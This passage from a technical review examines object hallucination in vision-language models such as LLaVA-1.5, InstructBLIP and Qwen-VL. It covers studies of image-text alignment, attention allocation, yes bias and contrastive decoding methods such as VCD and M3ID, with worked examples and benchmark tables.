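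In a third comparison, the team kept the original images and used hallucinated captions from GPT-5.5 as the wrong examples. Accuracy reached only 84.9 percent. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from correcting visual errors. The result favours contrasting images for this purpose, but POPE's questions contain almost no text that could mislead the model, so they suit methods that correct visual errors.

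Hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions barely changed on CHAIR. CHAIR_s fell from 50.8 to 49.4 percent, which is well within the margin of error of a 500-image test, and CHAIR_i fell from 14.2 to 13.7 percent. The CHAIR score on AMBER improved more, from 11.2 to 8.9 percent, with almost no loss of coverage. Removing text directions had shown the reverse pattern for this model, raising POPE by one point and lowering CHAIR_s by seven.

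### Comparing models with more or less alignment training

Another approach is to compare existing models. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with CoSimUE, a benchmark that pairs MSCOCO photographs with edited versions. One set of pairs tests for co-occurrence errors. GPT-5 suggested objects likely to appear in the scene, and an image generator redrew the photograph to include them. The other set tests whether models confuse objects that look alike, using small random changes the generator made to the picture. People kept 502 of the 2,000 edits.

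The correct answer flips between the two pictures, so random guessing would give a pair accuracy of 25 percent. The table shows four comparisons in which the second model had more training on images with text, or let that training change more of its parameters. (LoRA is a method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone.)

| Comparison | Co-occurrence pairs correct (%) | Similarity pairs correct (%) |
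|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA → full tuning | 22.2 → 28.9 | 34.2 → 35.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl, pretraining only → full tuning | 6.8 → 27.2 | 17.8 → 33.3 |
| BLIP-2 → InstructBLIP, larger language model | 32.3 → 24.0 | 31.0 → 39.1 |
| BLIP-2 → InstructBLIP, smaller language model | 30.9 → 9.2 | 43.3 → 27.5 |

In the first two rows, more training on paired data went with fewer errors of both kinds, but the fully tuned models still score only slightly above random guessing on the co-occurrence pairs. A fixed preference for yes or no pushes pair accuracy below chance, so full tuning may have done little more than weaken that preference.

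The third row looks like evidence that coupling image features with text can increase some errors. InstructBLIP adds instruction tuning to BLIP-2 and passes the user's instruction to the module that extracts image features, so text influences those features before they reach the language model. It made fewer similarity errors but more co-occurrence errors, and He and colleagues suggest that "tighter linguistic coupling" may have caused the increase.

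Their own results for the smaller language model, in the last row, don't show the same trade-off, since InstructBLIP did worse on both kinds of pair. The similarity gain in the third row is also fragile. The published percentages imply about 174 similarity pairs, so the gain is a difference of 14 pairs.

The rise in co-occurrence errors appears with both language models, but coupling is only one possible cause. With the larger language model, BLIP-2 answered yes to 33.5 percent of the questions and InstructBLIP to 69.7 percent, although their accuracy was almost the same. The false-yes rate was therefore about 18 percent for BLIP-2 and 57 percent for InstructBLIP. Instruction data that mostly describes what is present could cause that difference on its own. The two models differ both in instruction tuning and in how text reaches the image features, so comparing them can't separate the effects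 of the two.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) examined InstructBLIP's feature extractor in *Understanding Multimodal Hallucination with Parameter-Free Representation Alignment*. For each image, they found the 100 others with the most similar features and the 100 that shared the most labelled objects with it, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. A large overlap means the features capture which objects are present.

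When each image came with a randomly chosen instruction, this score dropped sharply in InstructBLIP and much less in LLaVA, so the instruction reshapes InstructBLIP's image features. But giving every image the same instruction slightly improved the score. Text can evidently change what the features emphasise without removing information about objects.

The same team used the measure to compare ten models. Models whose features contained more object information tended to have higher POPE accuracy, with a correlation of 0.78 on one set of images and 0.70 on another. The team then replaced the object labels with one-sentence descriptions of each image, to measure how well the features matched short captions. The correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.27, too weak to distinguish from chance with only ten models. This is some evidence that features need to contain information about which objects are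 present, and that matching the gist of a caption doesn't ensure they do.

### Putting the question inside the picture

One way to reduce the separation between image and text is to give the model all its input as an image. In *Cure or Poison?*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) did this by printing each question in a white strip below the photograph and removing the text prompt, a method they call Prompt-in-Image. The table shows results on 1,000 questions from the adversarial version of POPE. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to describe the picture instead of answering, so they also received a short text instruction to answer the question in the image.

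| Model | Accuracy (%) | Yes rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.2 → 84.3 | 32 → 38 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.0 → 55.0 | 62 → 99 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 74.4 → 54.0 | 53 → 99 |

A blank strip made almost no difference, so the printed words caused these changes. Wang, Wang and Cai attribute the collapse of the last two models to their CLIP-based encoders, whose final layers focus on printed text. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder was trained on documents and images containing text, and its features for the photograph hardly changed when the words were added.

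The researchers attribute the Qwen2.5-VL result to a smaller modality gap. On 35 images, the average distance between image vectors and caption vectors was 12 percent smaller with the printed prompt. But the model wrote a new caption in each condition, so the caption vectors changed along with the image vectors. Printing words in an image might also be enough to move its features closer to text.

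The POPE gain comes from Qwen2.5-VL finding more of the objects that are present, not from inventing fewer objects. If half of the questions concern present objects, the published figures imply that the model recognised about 72 percent of them with the printed question, up from 62 percent, while its false-yes rate rose from about 2 to 4 percent. ACFT, also meant to improve alignment, had the same effect on this model.

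Its descriptions did improve on CHAIR, with CHAIR_s falling from 32.3 to 24.7 percent and CHAIR_i from 8.8 to 6.7 percent. The researchers illustrate this with a longer and more accurate caption, but they don't report recall or average length for the whole set, so the printed prompt may also have led the model to name fewer objects.

### Do the two sides conflict?

Saini and colleagues measure how much of an image vector lies in directions that text in general shares, while Xu and colleagues measure whether the vector matches its own correct caption. A vector can do well on both measures or badly on both, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

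Suppose axis 1 is a direction shared by all text, axis 2 represents a table and axis 3 a chair. A photograph shows a table and no chair, and its correct caption has the vector (6, 3, 0). One model represents the photograph as (6, 3, 0) and another as (6, 2.1, 2.1), which wrongly suggests a chair.

| Image vector | Share of length along axis 1 | Similarity to the caption | Similarity without axis 1 |
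|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3, 0) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (6, 2.1, 2.1) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Two image vectors can be almost equally close to text in general even when only one represents the right objects. The direction that text vectors share makes both image vectors similar to the correct caption, which hides most of the difference between them. Removing that direction from the image and caption vectors makes the error easier to detect. Removing the shared direction and matching images more closely to their correct captions could therefore both help the same model.

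The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If we remove axis 1 from the first image vector but leave the caption unchanged, their similarity falls from 1.00 to 0.45, although the image vector keeps all its information about the table. A researcher who tracked only similarity would conclude that alignment had worsened.

The average distance between CLIP's image and text vectors can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved the two sets of vectors towards each other in small steps and tested CLIP on ten image classification datasets. The gap between the sets shrank at every step, but accuracy rose at first and then fell.

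CLIP chooses the label with the highest similarity, so its answer depends on the margin between labels. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 0.30 with "cat" and 0.28 with "dog". If the shift adds 0.01 to the first and 0.05 to the second, the picture is closer to both labels and the answer is now wrong. To see why the shift favours some labels, let *g* be the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector. The method subtracts α*g* from each image vector *x* and adds it to each label vector $t_c$, which gives

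$$(x - \alpha g)\cdot(t_c + \alpha g) = x\cdot t_c + \alpha\, x\cdot g - \alpha\, g\cdot t_c - \alpha^2 \lVert g\rVert^2$$

For a given image, only the first and third terms differ between labels. The third doesn't depend on the image, so it favours the same labels for every picture. Sato and colleagues found that predictions did concentrate on those labels as accuracy fell. Two methods that narrowed the gap through training kept or improved accuracy, so a smaller gap isn't harmful in itself. These results concern classification rather than hallucination, but a yes-or-no answer about a chair also depends on a margin between the evidence for and against one.

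*DeepAlign*, by Li, Miao and colleagues, takes a position between the two views. It argues that models align what a picture shares with its caption, such as a teddy bear and a scarf, but misalign specific attributes, such as their colours, and lose details that captions rarely mention, such as texture and lighting. Its training method therefore moves image vectors towards text and also makes the similarities between image patches resemble those in DINOv2, the encoder trained without text.

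As evidence of lost detail, they gave a text-only model a caption in place of the image and asked it questions about counting, depth and matching points. It did about as well as LLaVA-1.5 did with the image. This supports the idea that LLaVA-1.5 gets little from a picture beyond what a caption would contain, though it may also lack the skills to answer such questions even with good image features.

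To separate the two explanations, researchers could take one trained model and vary the two quantities independently. They could scale the part of each visual token that lies along the leading text directions to 0, 50, 100 and 150 percent of its original size. They could also vary how well the rest of the token matches the correct caption, for example by mixing in features from an edited copy of the photograph that contains the missing chair. They would have to keep each vector's total length constant and repeat the scaling on equally large components unrelated to text, so that a stronger visual signal wouldn't be mistaken for the removal of a language bias.

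For each combination, they would measure how often the model reports absent objects that are likely, how often it reports absent objects that are unlikely, and how many present objects it misses. If over-alignment causes hallucination, enlarging the text component should raise false reports of likely objects even when the match to the caption stays the same, and the unrelated directions should have less effect. If a poor match is the cause, false reports should increase as the match worsens and hardly change with the text component. If both matter, the results would also show whether a large text component makes a poor match more harmful, which neither team has tested.

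## How does attention to text and to the image affect hallucination?

A model can have good image features and still make little use of them when it picks the next word. Several studies attribute this to how the model divides its attention among the image, the prompt and the text it has already generated. They broadly agree that hallucination is more common when the image has less influence on the output, but differ on whether the remedy is more attention to the image. Some experiments reduced errors by directing attention to the user's question instead.

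### One budget for image and text

Each attention head in a language model weighs the earlier positions separately. If a head gives position *j* the raw score $s_j$, the weight of that position and the head's output are

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j\, u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the information available from position *j*. The weights add up to one, so a head can give one position more weight only by giving others less.

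In LLaVA, the positions form four groups, in this order: the system message (a fixed text with general instructions), the visual tokens, the user's prompt and the words already written. Suppose that when a caption begins, the values of $e^{s_j}$ add up to 70 for the system message, 20 for the image and 10 for the prompt. If the caption's own words later add 25, the total grows from 100 to 125, and the image's share of attention falls from 20 to 16 percent even though its scores haven't changed.

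| Situation | System message | Image | Prompt | Words already written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Later in the caption | 56% | 16% | 8% | 20% |
| Later, with the image's total doubled | 48% | 28% | 7% | 17% |

The last row shows why experiments on attention are hard to interpret. Raising attention to the image also lowers attention to everything else, and either change could cause a better result.

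The system message's large share of attention is realistic. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which the system message often received over 70 percent of the attention. Much of this goes to attention sinks, tokens that draw heavy attention but carry little meaning, such as the marker that opens the sequence.

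### Reliance on the image falls as the answer grows

In 2024, Favero, Zancato and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, measured the image's influence on the output instead of its attention weights. At each step of a caption, they calculated the probabilities of the next word with the image and again without it. They then measured the Hellinger distance between the two sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*:

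$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\bigr)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if the two predictions have no possible word in common. If "toaster" and "fridge" are the only options, and the image raises the probability of "toaster" from 20 to 80 percent, the distance is 0.45.

In LLaVA's captions of MSCOCO images, the average distance fell as the captions grew, while the number of invented objects rose. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, since any two things that change as a caption grows will be correlated. A falling distance can also be harmless. Favero and colleagues point out that a caption may already contain enough visual information to make the next word likely without the image, as happened with "kitchen" in one of their examples.

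They tested their explanation by changing how LLaVA chooses words. Their rule, M3ID (Multi-Modal Mutual Information Decoding), favours words that the image makes more likely, and does so more strongly as the text gets longer. For a word *y* at position *t*,

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{image, text}) + \bigl(e^{\lambda t}-1\bigr)\log\frac{p(y \mid \text{image, text})}{p(y \mid \text{text})}$$

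With λ at 0.02, the best setting tested, the factor in front of the second term is 0.22 after 10 tokens and 1.7 after 50. Suppose that at the 50th token the model gives "fridge" a probability of 28 percent with the image and 40 percent without it, and "toaster" 20 percent with the image and 5 percent without it. Ordinary decoding would favour "fridge", but M3ID favours "toaster" by about 14 to 1. The correction is not applied when the model gives any word a probability of at least 30 percent, which protects predictable words such as "of".

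M3ID lowered CHAIR_i for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA from 8.1 to 5.9 percent, and the share of real objects that the captions mentioned rose from 53.3 to 55.1 percent. A similar rule that doesn't strengthen its preference for the image as the caption goes on did almost as well, with a CHAIR_i of 6.3 percent and 55.2 percent of real objects mentioned. Most of the gain therefore came from favouring the image, rather than from that strengthening. But Favero and colleagues report that M3ID held up better than the other rules in captions about twice as long.

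Favouring the image more strongly eventually made the captions worse. With λ at 0.1, CHAIR_i was 7.2 percent and the captions mentioned only 45.5 percent of the real objects. The rule penalises anything the text makes likely, including objects that are in the image, such as the man holding a dog's leash.

### Is length to blame, or what the model has already written?

Objects named late in a description are more likely to be hallucinated than those named early. This is separate from the arithmetic by which longer captions raise CHAIR_s. One explanation is that errors accumulate as the text gets longer. Another, proposed by Zheng, Qian and colleagues in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), is that the model runs out of objects it can recognise but still has to avoid repeating itself and produce a complete description, so it adds things that would suit the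 scene.

Two tests on 500 MSCOCO images changed what the model had left to describe. One cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area and updated its labels. The other added two sentences describing the image to the prompt, then asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier, relative to the response's length. Adding more descriptive sentences moved them earlier still.

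The second test doesn't fully separate length from content, because the added sentences also lengthen the text before the answer. An invented object could appear earlier in the answer but still follow just as many words overall. A useful control would add sentences of the same length that name no objects. Cropping avoids this problem, but a model shown half a kitchen may correctly predict objects outside the frame, and the updated labels will count them as invented.

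The researchers also asked for a description of each image with five different prompts. Hallucinated objects that appeared in only one of the five responses made up about 30 percent of all hallucinations on average, which suggests that many errors depend on the image rather than chance. However, the calculation counts an object once for every response that mentions it, so repeated objects carry more weight. For example, if three objects appear once each and a fourth appears in all five responses, the single appearances make up three eighths of the total, although they account for three of the four objects.

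Their remedy, HalTrapper, provides better evidence that length alone doesn't determine the error rate. To find suspect objects, it adds "There is also" to a finished description, which tends to draw out an invented object, and looks for earlier objects with similar attention maps. It also asks the model to imagine what lies outside the frame. It then makes the suspect objects less likely when the model writes the description again. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_s fell from 52.2 to 41.6 percent, while average length changed only from 100.8 to 100.0 and recall from 80.3 to 80.1 percent. The result is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because suppressing a suspect object would reduce errors regardless of why the model had named it.

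### Text tokens that outweigh the image

Other studies try to identify which tokens take too much attention. Agrawal, KV and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings*, plotted attention in the first six layers of Video-LLaVA. Its input has 35 text tokens, then 256 visual tokens, then the rest of the text. The text at both ends received much more attention than the visual tokens between them. This part of the study was observational and didn't compare correct answers with hallucinated ones. The opening tokens also include attention sinks, so heavy attention there doesn't show that the model relies on language.

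The researchers then changed the model and retrained it. Their method, VisAlign, averages the visual tokens into one vector $\bar v$, attaches this to each text vector $t_i$, and uses a learned matrix *W* to bring the result back to the normal size:

$$t_i' = W\,[\,t_i\,;\,\bar v\,]$$

Attention became more evenly spread, and accuracy on a hard version of POPE rose from 54.1 to 57.1 percent. If half of the objects asked about were present, the published precision and recall imply that the false-yes rate fell from about 91 to 84 percent. Another model, Open-Qwen2VL, had originally said no to almost everything. Its accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 53.1 to 55.7 percent, but it hallucinated more, with its false-yes rate rising from about 2 to 36 percent.

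Retraining also can't show that the new attention pattern reduced Video-LLaVA's errors. After VisAlign, every text token includes a summary of the image, so attention to text is partly attention to the image.

*Taming the Phantom* (Ouyang, Wang et al., 2026) estimates the influence of individual tokens by multiplying each attention weight by the sensitivity of the model's loss to that weight. In examples with hallucinations, a few text tokens, which the paper calls phantom tokens, had several times as much influence on the image positions as the visual tokens did. This happened in the middle layers, where visual tokens mainly influence one another.

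With causal attention and LLaVA's usual input order, the only text that image positions can attend to is the text before them, mainly the system message. The phantom tokens in LLaVA are therefore probably part of that fixed text, not words in the question that suggest a particular object.

Based on this observation, Ouyang and colleagues weakened the connections from phantom tokens to image positions during inference and strengthened those from the most influential visual tokens. On the adversarial version of POPE, LLaVA-1.5's F1 rose from 76.8 to 86.2 percent. CHAIR_s fell from 47.6 to 42.5 percent, and recall rose slightly. In a separate test, weakening the phantom connections more gave better POPE scores, so these connections seem to affect the answers.

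The researchers say they cut the connections completely, but their formula sets the raw score to zero, which still leaves some attention. If a phantom token scores 4 and two other tokens score 0, setting the phantom token's score to 0 lowers its weight from 96 to 33 percent.

### Attention to useless parts of the image

A model can also attend to image tokens that don't help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, translated the vectors at the image positions into their most likely words at each layer. For a patch showing a phone, LLaVA-1.5's early layers gave nonsense, but "phone" appeared after layer 20. Some background patches drew heavy attention yet gave the same meaningless string, "kwiet", through most of the layers. The researchers call these inert tokens.

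They examined the 300 heads that paid most attention to the image. When the model named an invented object, a larger share of that attention went to inert tokens than when it named a real one. This is a correlation, and their own intervention casts doubt on the simplest causal explanation, that attention to inert tokens causes hallucination. Reducing that attention on top of their main remedy didn't help. CHAIR_s was between 19.0 and 20.2 percent at the four levels of reduction they tested, compared with 18.2 percent without the reduction.

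The main remedy selects the heads that pay most attention to the other visual tokens when the model names real objects, then increases those heads' attention to the image. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s from 48.2 to 18.2 percent and left F1 almost unchanged (76.4 and 76.7 percent). When Chen and colleagues chose heads by their total attention to the image, CHAIR_s fell further, to 7.8 percent, but F1 dropped to 65.8 percent because the descriptions left out more real objects. The choice of heads therefore matters a great deal, but reducing attention to the inert tokens doesn't help.

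Inert tokens may also be linked to alignment training. They received almost all the attention in a version of LLaVA-1.5 that had not yet been instruction-tuned. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to use these tokens to store visual features it can't match to text, but they haven't tested this.

### Why do models say yes?

A yes-or-no answer is only one word long, so a bias towards yes can't come from the answer getting longer. But the text of the prompt still separates that word from the image. Favero and colleagues treated the prompt as if the model had already written it. M3ID then lowered the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's yes rate on POPE from 83.7 to 61.8 percent, and the model's accuracy rose from 63.8 to 77.5 percent.

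Chan and colleagues argue that the bias arises because the system message takes attention away from both the image and the question in the last quarter of the model's layers, and the model then defaults to answering yes. They tested this by moving attention between the system message, the image and the question in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers. The table shows the results on HallusionBench, where the correct answer is yes for 42.2 percent of the questions.

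| Change in the last eight layers | Accuracy | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 89.8% |
| Remove attention to the system message | 45.7% | 89.3% |
| Move it to the image and the question | 53.3% | 59.6% |
| Move it to the image only | 51.5% | 65.8% |
| Move it to the question only | 58.0% | 39.1% |
| Move the question's attention to the image | 47.2% | 83.4% |

Removing attention from the system message did almost nothing by itself. Moving that attention to the question reduced hallucination more than moving it to the image, so too little attention to the image can't be the whole explanation. If the system message has 70 percent of the attention, redistributing it proportionally more than triples the weight of both the image and the question. The benefit may come from strengthening those signals, and the system message may just be a convenient source of that weight.

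The effect on object hallucination is clearer on POPE. The next table lists the rates for present and absent objects, calculated from the published accuracy and yes rates, before and after attention was moved from the system message to the image and the question.

| POPE version | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 90% → 81% | 26% → 10% | 82.2% → 85.1% |
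| Popular | 90% → 81% | 14% → 5% | 88.0% → 87.8% |
| Random | 90% → 81% | 9% → 3% | 90.4% → 88.7% |

Chan and colleagues think the change gives the model access to finer detail, which helps only when a question requires it. But a general shift towards answering no would produce the same pattern. In every version, the share of present objects that the model missed rose by about 9 percentage points. Accuracy improved only on the adversarial questions, where the change corrected enough false yes answers to outweigh that loss. On MME, a broader test, the model already answered yes too rarely, and its accuracy fell from 79.0 to 72.8 percent.

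Questions with the options A and B help separate the two explanations. If the model had gained access to finer detail, it should have improved on these as well. On one benchmark, accuracy rose by 5.8 points for yes-or-no questions but by only 0.4 for A-or-B questions. This suggests that the intervention mostly weakened a preference for the word "yes". A useful comparison would leave attention unchanged and require a higher probability before accepting a yes.

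The result also depends on the model. LLaVA-NeXT-7B responded much like LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 showed no consistent gain from the proportional change, and Qwen2-VL-7B never improved by more than half a percent. Attention to the system message is therefore a plausible cause of yes bias in some LLaVA models, but there is little evidence for it in other models. This explanation is also compatible with the older one, that instruction data contains too few examples with the answer no. Training could create the yes bias, and attention in the last layers could affect how easily the image and the question override it.

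### Can a model pay too little attention to text?

Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Modality Bias in LVLMs*, argue that the balance of attention between image and text can affect hallucination. They added up each generated word's attention to the image and to the prompt in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat. Invented objects in captions tended to come with heavy attention to the image and little to the prompt. Wrong yes-or-no answers showed the opposite pattern, while attention was more evenly balanced for correct words.

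In LLaVA-1.5, increasing the raw attention scores for the prompt alone lowered CHAIR_s from 47.6 to 35.8 percent, slightly more than doing so for the image alone (36.8 percent). Increasing both lowered it to 27.6 percent. These results contradict the idea that a model hallucinates objects only because it attends too much to text and too little to the image.

Zheng and Zhang's findings don't contradict those of Favero and colleagues, because "text" means different things in the two studies. Zheng and Zhang boosted attention to the user's prompt, whereas the model itself writes the text that builds up in a caption. Boosting attention to both the image and the prompt leaves less for the words already written, so it could reduce their influence.

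The effect of a boost is also irregular. The next table keeps the image boost at 0.5 and varies the boost to the prompt.

| Boost to the prompt | CHAIR_s | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 77.4% |
| 0.7 | 46.0% | 75.8% |
| 0.8 | 39.6% | 77.4% |
| 0.9 | 34.8% | 75.9% |
| 0.93 | 27.6% | 73.4% |
| 1.0 | 7.8% | 63.3% |

A boost of 0.7 cancelled most of the benefit of boosting the image. Stronger boosts reduced hallucination, but F1 fell at the highest settings, which suggests the model was naming fewer real objects. If hallucination came simply from an imbalance between image and prompt, we would expect it to change more smoothly with the size of the boost.

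The two studies of prompt attention also differ on yes-or-no questions. Zheng and Zhang associate wrong answers with too little attention to the image, while Chan and colleagues got the largest improvement by increasing the model's attention to the question.

### Attention is not the same as use

Part of the disagreement may arise because a token's attention weight doesn't measure how much information the model takes from it. In a head's output, the weight $w_j$ multiplies the information vector $u_j$, so a weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.07, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.1. This would explain why removing attention to the system message hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's answers.

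Zheng and colleagues tested whether the share of attention on the image can identify invented objects. They used AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen invented object as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing scores 50 percent. The image's share of attention scored 44.9 percent for LLaVA-1.5, 57.3 for Qwen-VL and 64.3 for MiniGPT-4. An object's position in the response scored about 71 percent for all three, and comparing the object's attention map with that of a likely invented object scored 76 to 82 percent. The location of attention within the image therefore seems more informative than the total amount.

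Information about the image can also reach the answer through the text. In LLaVA, the question comes after the visual tokens, so its positions can absorb information from the image in the early layers. A later layer that attends to the question may therefore get visual information indirectly, which could be why giving more attention to the question worked so well in the last eight layers. To test this, researchers could replace the vectors at the question's positions with those from a run on a different photograph, leaving the visual tokens and attention weights unchanged. If the answer then matched the other photograph, the question's positions must have been carrying visual information.

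Xiao and colleagues go further and argue that unusual attention patterns are often a symptom of hallucination, not its cause. In their view, visual tokens that attract heavy attention store information about the image that language priors prevent the model from using. They report that suppressing these tokens only moves the attention to new, unpredictable places. That fits with Chen and colleagues' finding that penalising inert tokens did not reduce hallucination.

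The two teams disagree about what the heavily attended tokens contain. Xiao and colleagues found that the words decoded from these tokens changed between layers for ordinary photographs but stayed stable for plain-coloured images, which they take as a sign that the tokens store visual information. Chen and colleagues found the same meaningless words across layers even in ordinary photographs. Some of these tokens may hold useful information while others don't. If so, a remedy that treats them all alike could remove visual evidence along with the noise.

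## Why is object hallucination hard to reduce without losing something else?

The knowledge that leads a model to invent a chair beside a table also helps it recognise a chair that is half hidden. In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) produced both effects by changing one phrase in the prompt. They showed a model three pictures in which a car got smaller, and the model's score for the word "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's size. When they changed the start of the prompt from "In this picture," to "On the road," the score for the smallest car rose sharply. The change also raised the score for "car" when the image was blank.

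In the earlier example of a dining table without chairs, the text favoured a chair by 9 to 1 and the image favoured absence by 4 to 1, so the model wrongly gave a chair a probability of 69 percent. If a second photograph has a chair almost hidden under the table, the image might favour absence by only 3 to 2. The odds of a chair are then 9 × 2/3 = 6 to 1, a probability of 86 percent, and the model is right.

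If a remedy cancels the language prior completely, the two probabilities fall to 20 and 40 percent. The model no longer invents the first chair, but it now misses the second. Better visual evidence could avoid this loss. If the evidence in the first image had favoured absence by 20 to 1, the probability of a chair there would have been 31 percent, even with the prior unchanged.

### How contrastive decoding works

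Contrastive decoding tries to remove the influence of the prior each time the model chooses a word. The best-known version is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). VCD runs the model once with the photograph and once with a copy covered in random noise. The noise hides much of the image, so the second run should depend more on the prior. For example, adding noise to a picture of a black banana made "black" less likely and "yellow" and "green" more likely.

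Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives each word *y* a raw score *s*. VCD replaces this with

$$s_{\text{new}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,s(y \mid \text{image}) - \alpha\,s(y \mid \text{noisy image})$$

where α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. Suppose a photograph shows a table and a plant but no chair, and the model is choosing between two words.

| Word | Score with the image | Score with the noisy image | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
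|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 62% | 43% |
| plant | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 38% | 57% |

The correction works here because the noise lowers the score of "plant" by 1.0 and that of "chair" by only 0.2. If the noise had lowered the score of "chair" by 1.2, its new score would have been 3.2 and its probability would have risen to 67 percent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCOR* that the method helps only when the noise lowers the real object's score more than the invented one's.

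Subtracting scores can also make absurd words likely, so Leng and colleagues added a plausibility constraint. It discards any word whose original probability is less than a tenth of the most likely word's.

The next table shows VCD's results on the adversarial version of POPE with MSCOCO images. The false-yes rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Yes to present objects (%) | Yes to absent objects (%) |
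|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.0 → 80.9 | 72.8 → 83.3 | 14.8 → 21.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.3 → 84.3 | 72.6 → 82.1 | 8.1 → 13.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.8 → 79.6 | 79.0 → 79.4 | 27.3 → 20.3 |

Accuracy rose for all three models, but only InstructBLIP hallucinated less. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL reported more absent objects than before, and their accuracy rose because they also recognised more of the objects that were present.

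### Where the gains come from

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce hallucination and that its gains on POPE come partly from a shift towards answering yes. LLaVA-1.5 mostly answered no when given a noisy image, so subtracting the scores it produced for that image made yes more likely for almost any question.

Whether this shift helps depends on how often the model already answered yes. On the random version of POPE with MSCOCO images, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes too rarely without VCD. VCD raised its yes rate from 39.2 to 46.4 percent and its accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On an adversarial set with images from the GQA dataset, the model already answered yes too often. VCD raised its yes rate from 54.0 to 63.3 percent, and its accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

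To show that this shift needs no second image, Yin and colleagues changed the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close. This raised accuracy on the random version to 89.6 percent, more than VCD did. If rebalancing the answers is useful, it can be done with less computation. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), for example, describes a method that reduces yes bias without contrastive decoding or extra training.

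The other source is the way the software picks words. Leng and colleagues compared VCD with sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability, whereas greedy decoding always takes the most likely word. When Yin and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 whether an image contained a cell phone, it gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent. Sampling would therefore produce a wrong answer about one time in eleven. The plausibility constraint removes "yes" because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, so the model always answers this question correctly.

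Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain under sampling, but its share varied between question sets. On the adversarial GQA questions, the constraint alone raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the full method. On the random questions, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 2.8 for the full method.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to descriptions and newer models. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that contained an invented object (CHAIR_s).

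| How the model chose words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Sampling with VCD, including the constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD did worse than the constraint alone on all three models, so the contrast seems to have increased hallucination. Greedy decoding did best and needs only one run of the model. The comparison doesn't include recall, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the contrast removes invented objects.

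The same researchers examined LLaVA-1.5's wrong yes answers on POPE. VCD pushed 96.5 percent of them further towards yes, and the push was almost as large as for correct yes answers. The researchers then replaced the contrast with a single constant added to every question's score. The best constant was 86.9 percent accurate, higher than greedy decoding (85.5 percent) or any of the three contrastive methods tested. They chose the constant by its accuracy on the same questions, so it might do less well on new ones. But a constant contains no information about any image, so this result suggests that the contrastive methods' gains came from moving the threshold between yes and no.

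### A partial defence

Chen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but argue that contrastive methods differ from one another. In their yes-or-no test, VCD raised the false-yes rate from 8.1 to 10.4 percent. AvisC, which alters the visual tokens instead of adding noise to the photograph, lowered it from 8.1 to 7.0 percent and raised the rate of correct yes answers from 74.4 to 76.0 percent. A simple shift towards yes or no can't produce both improvements.

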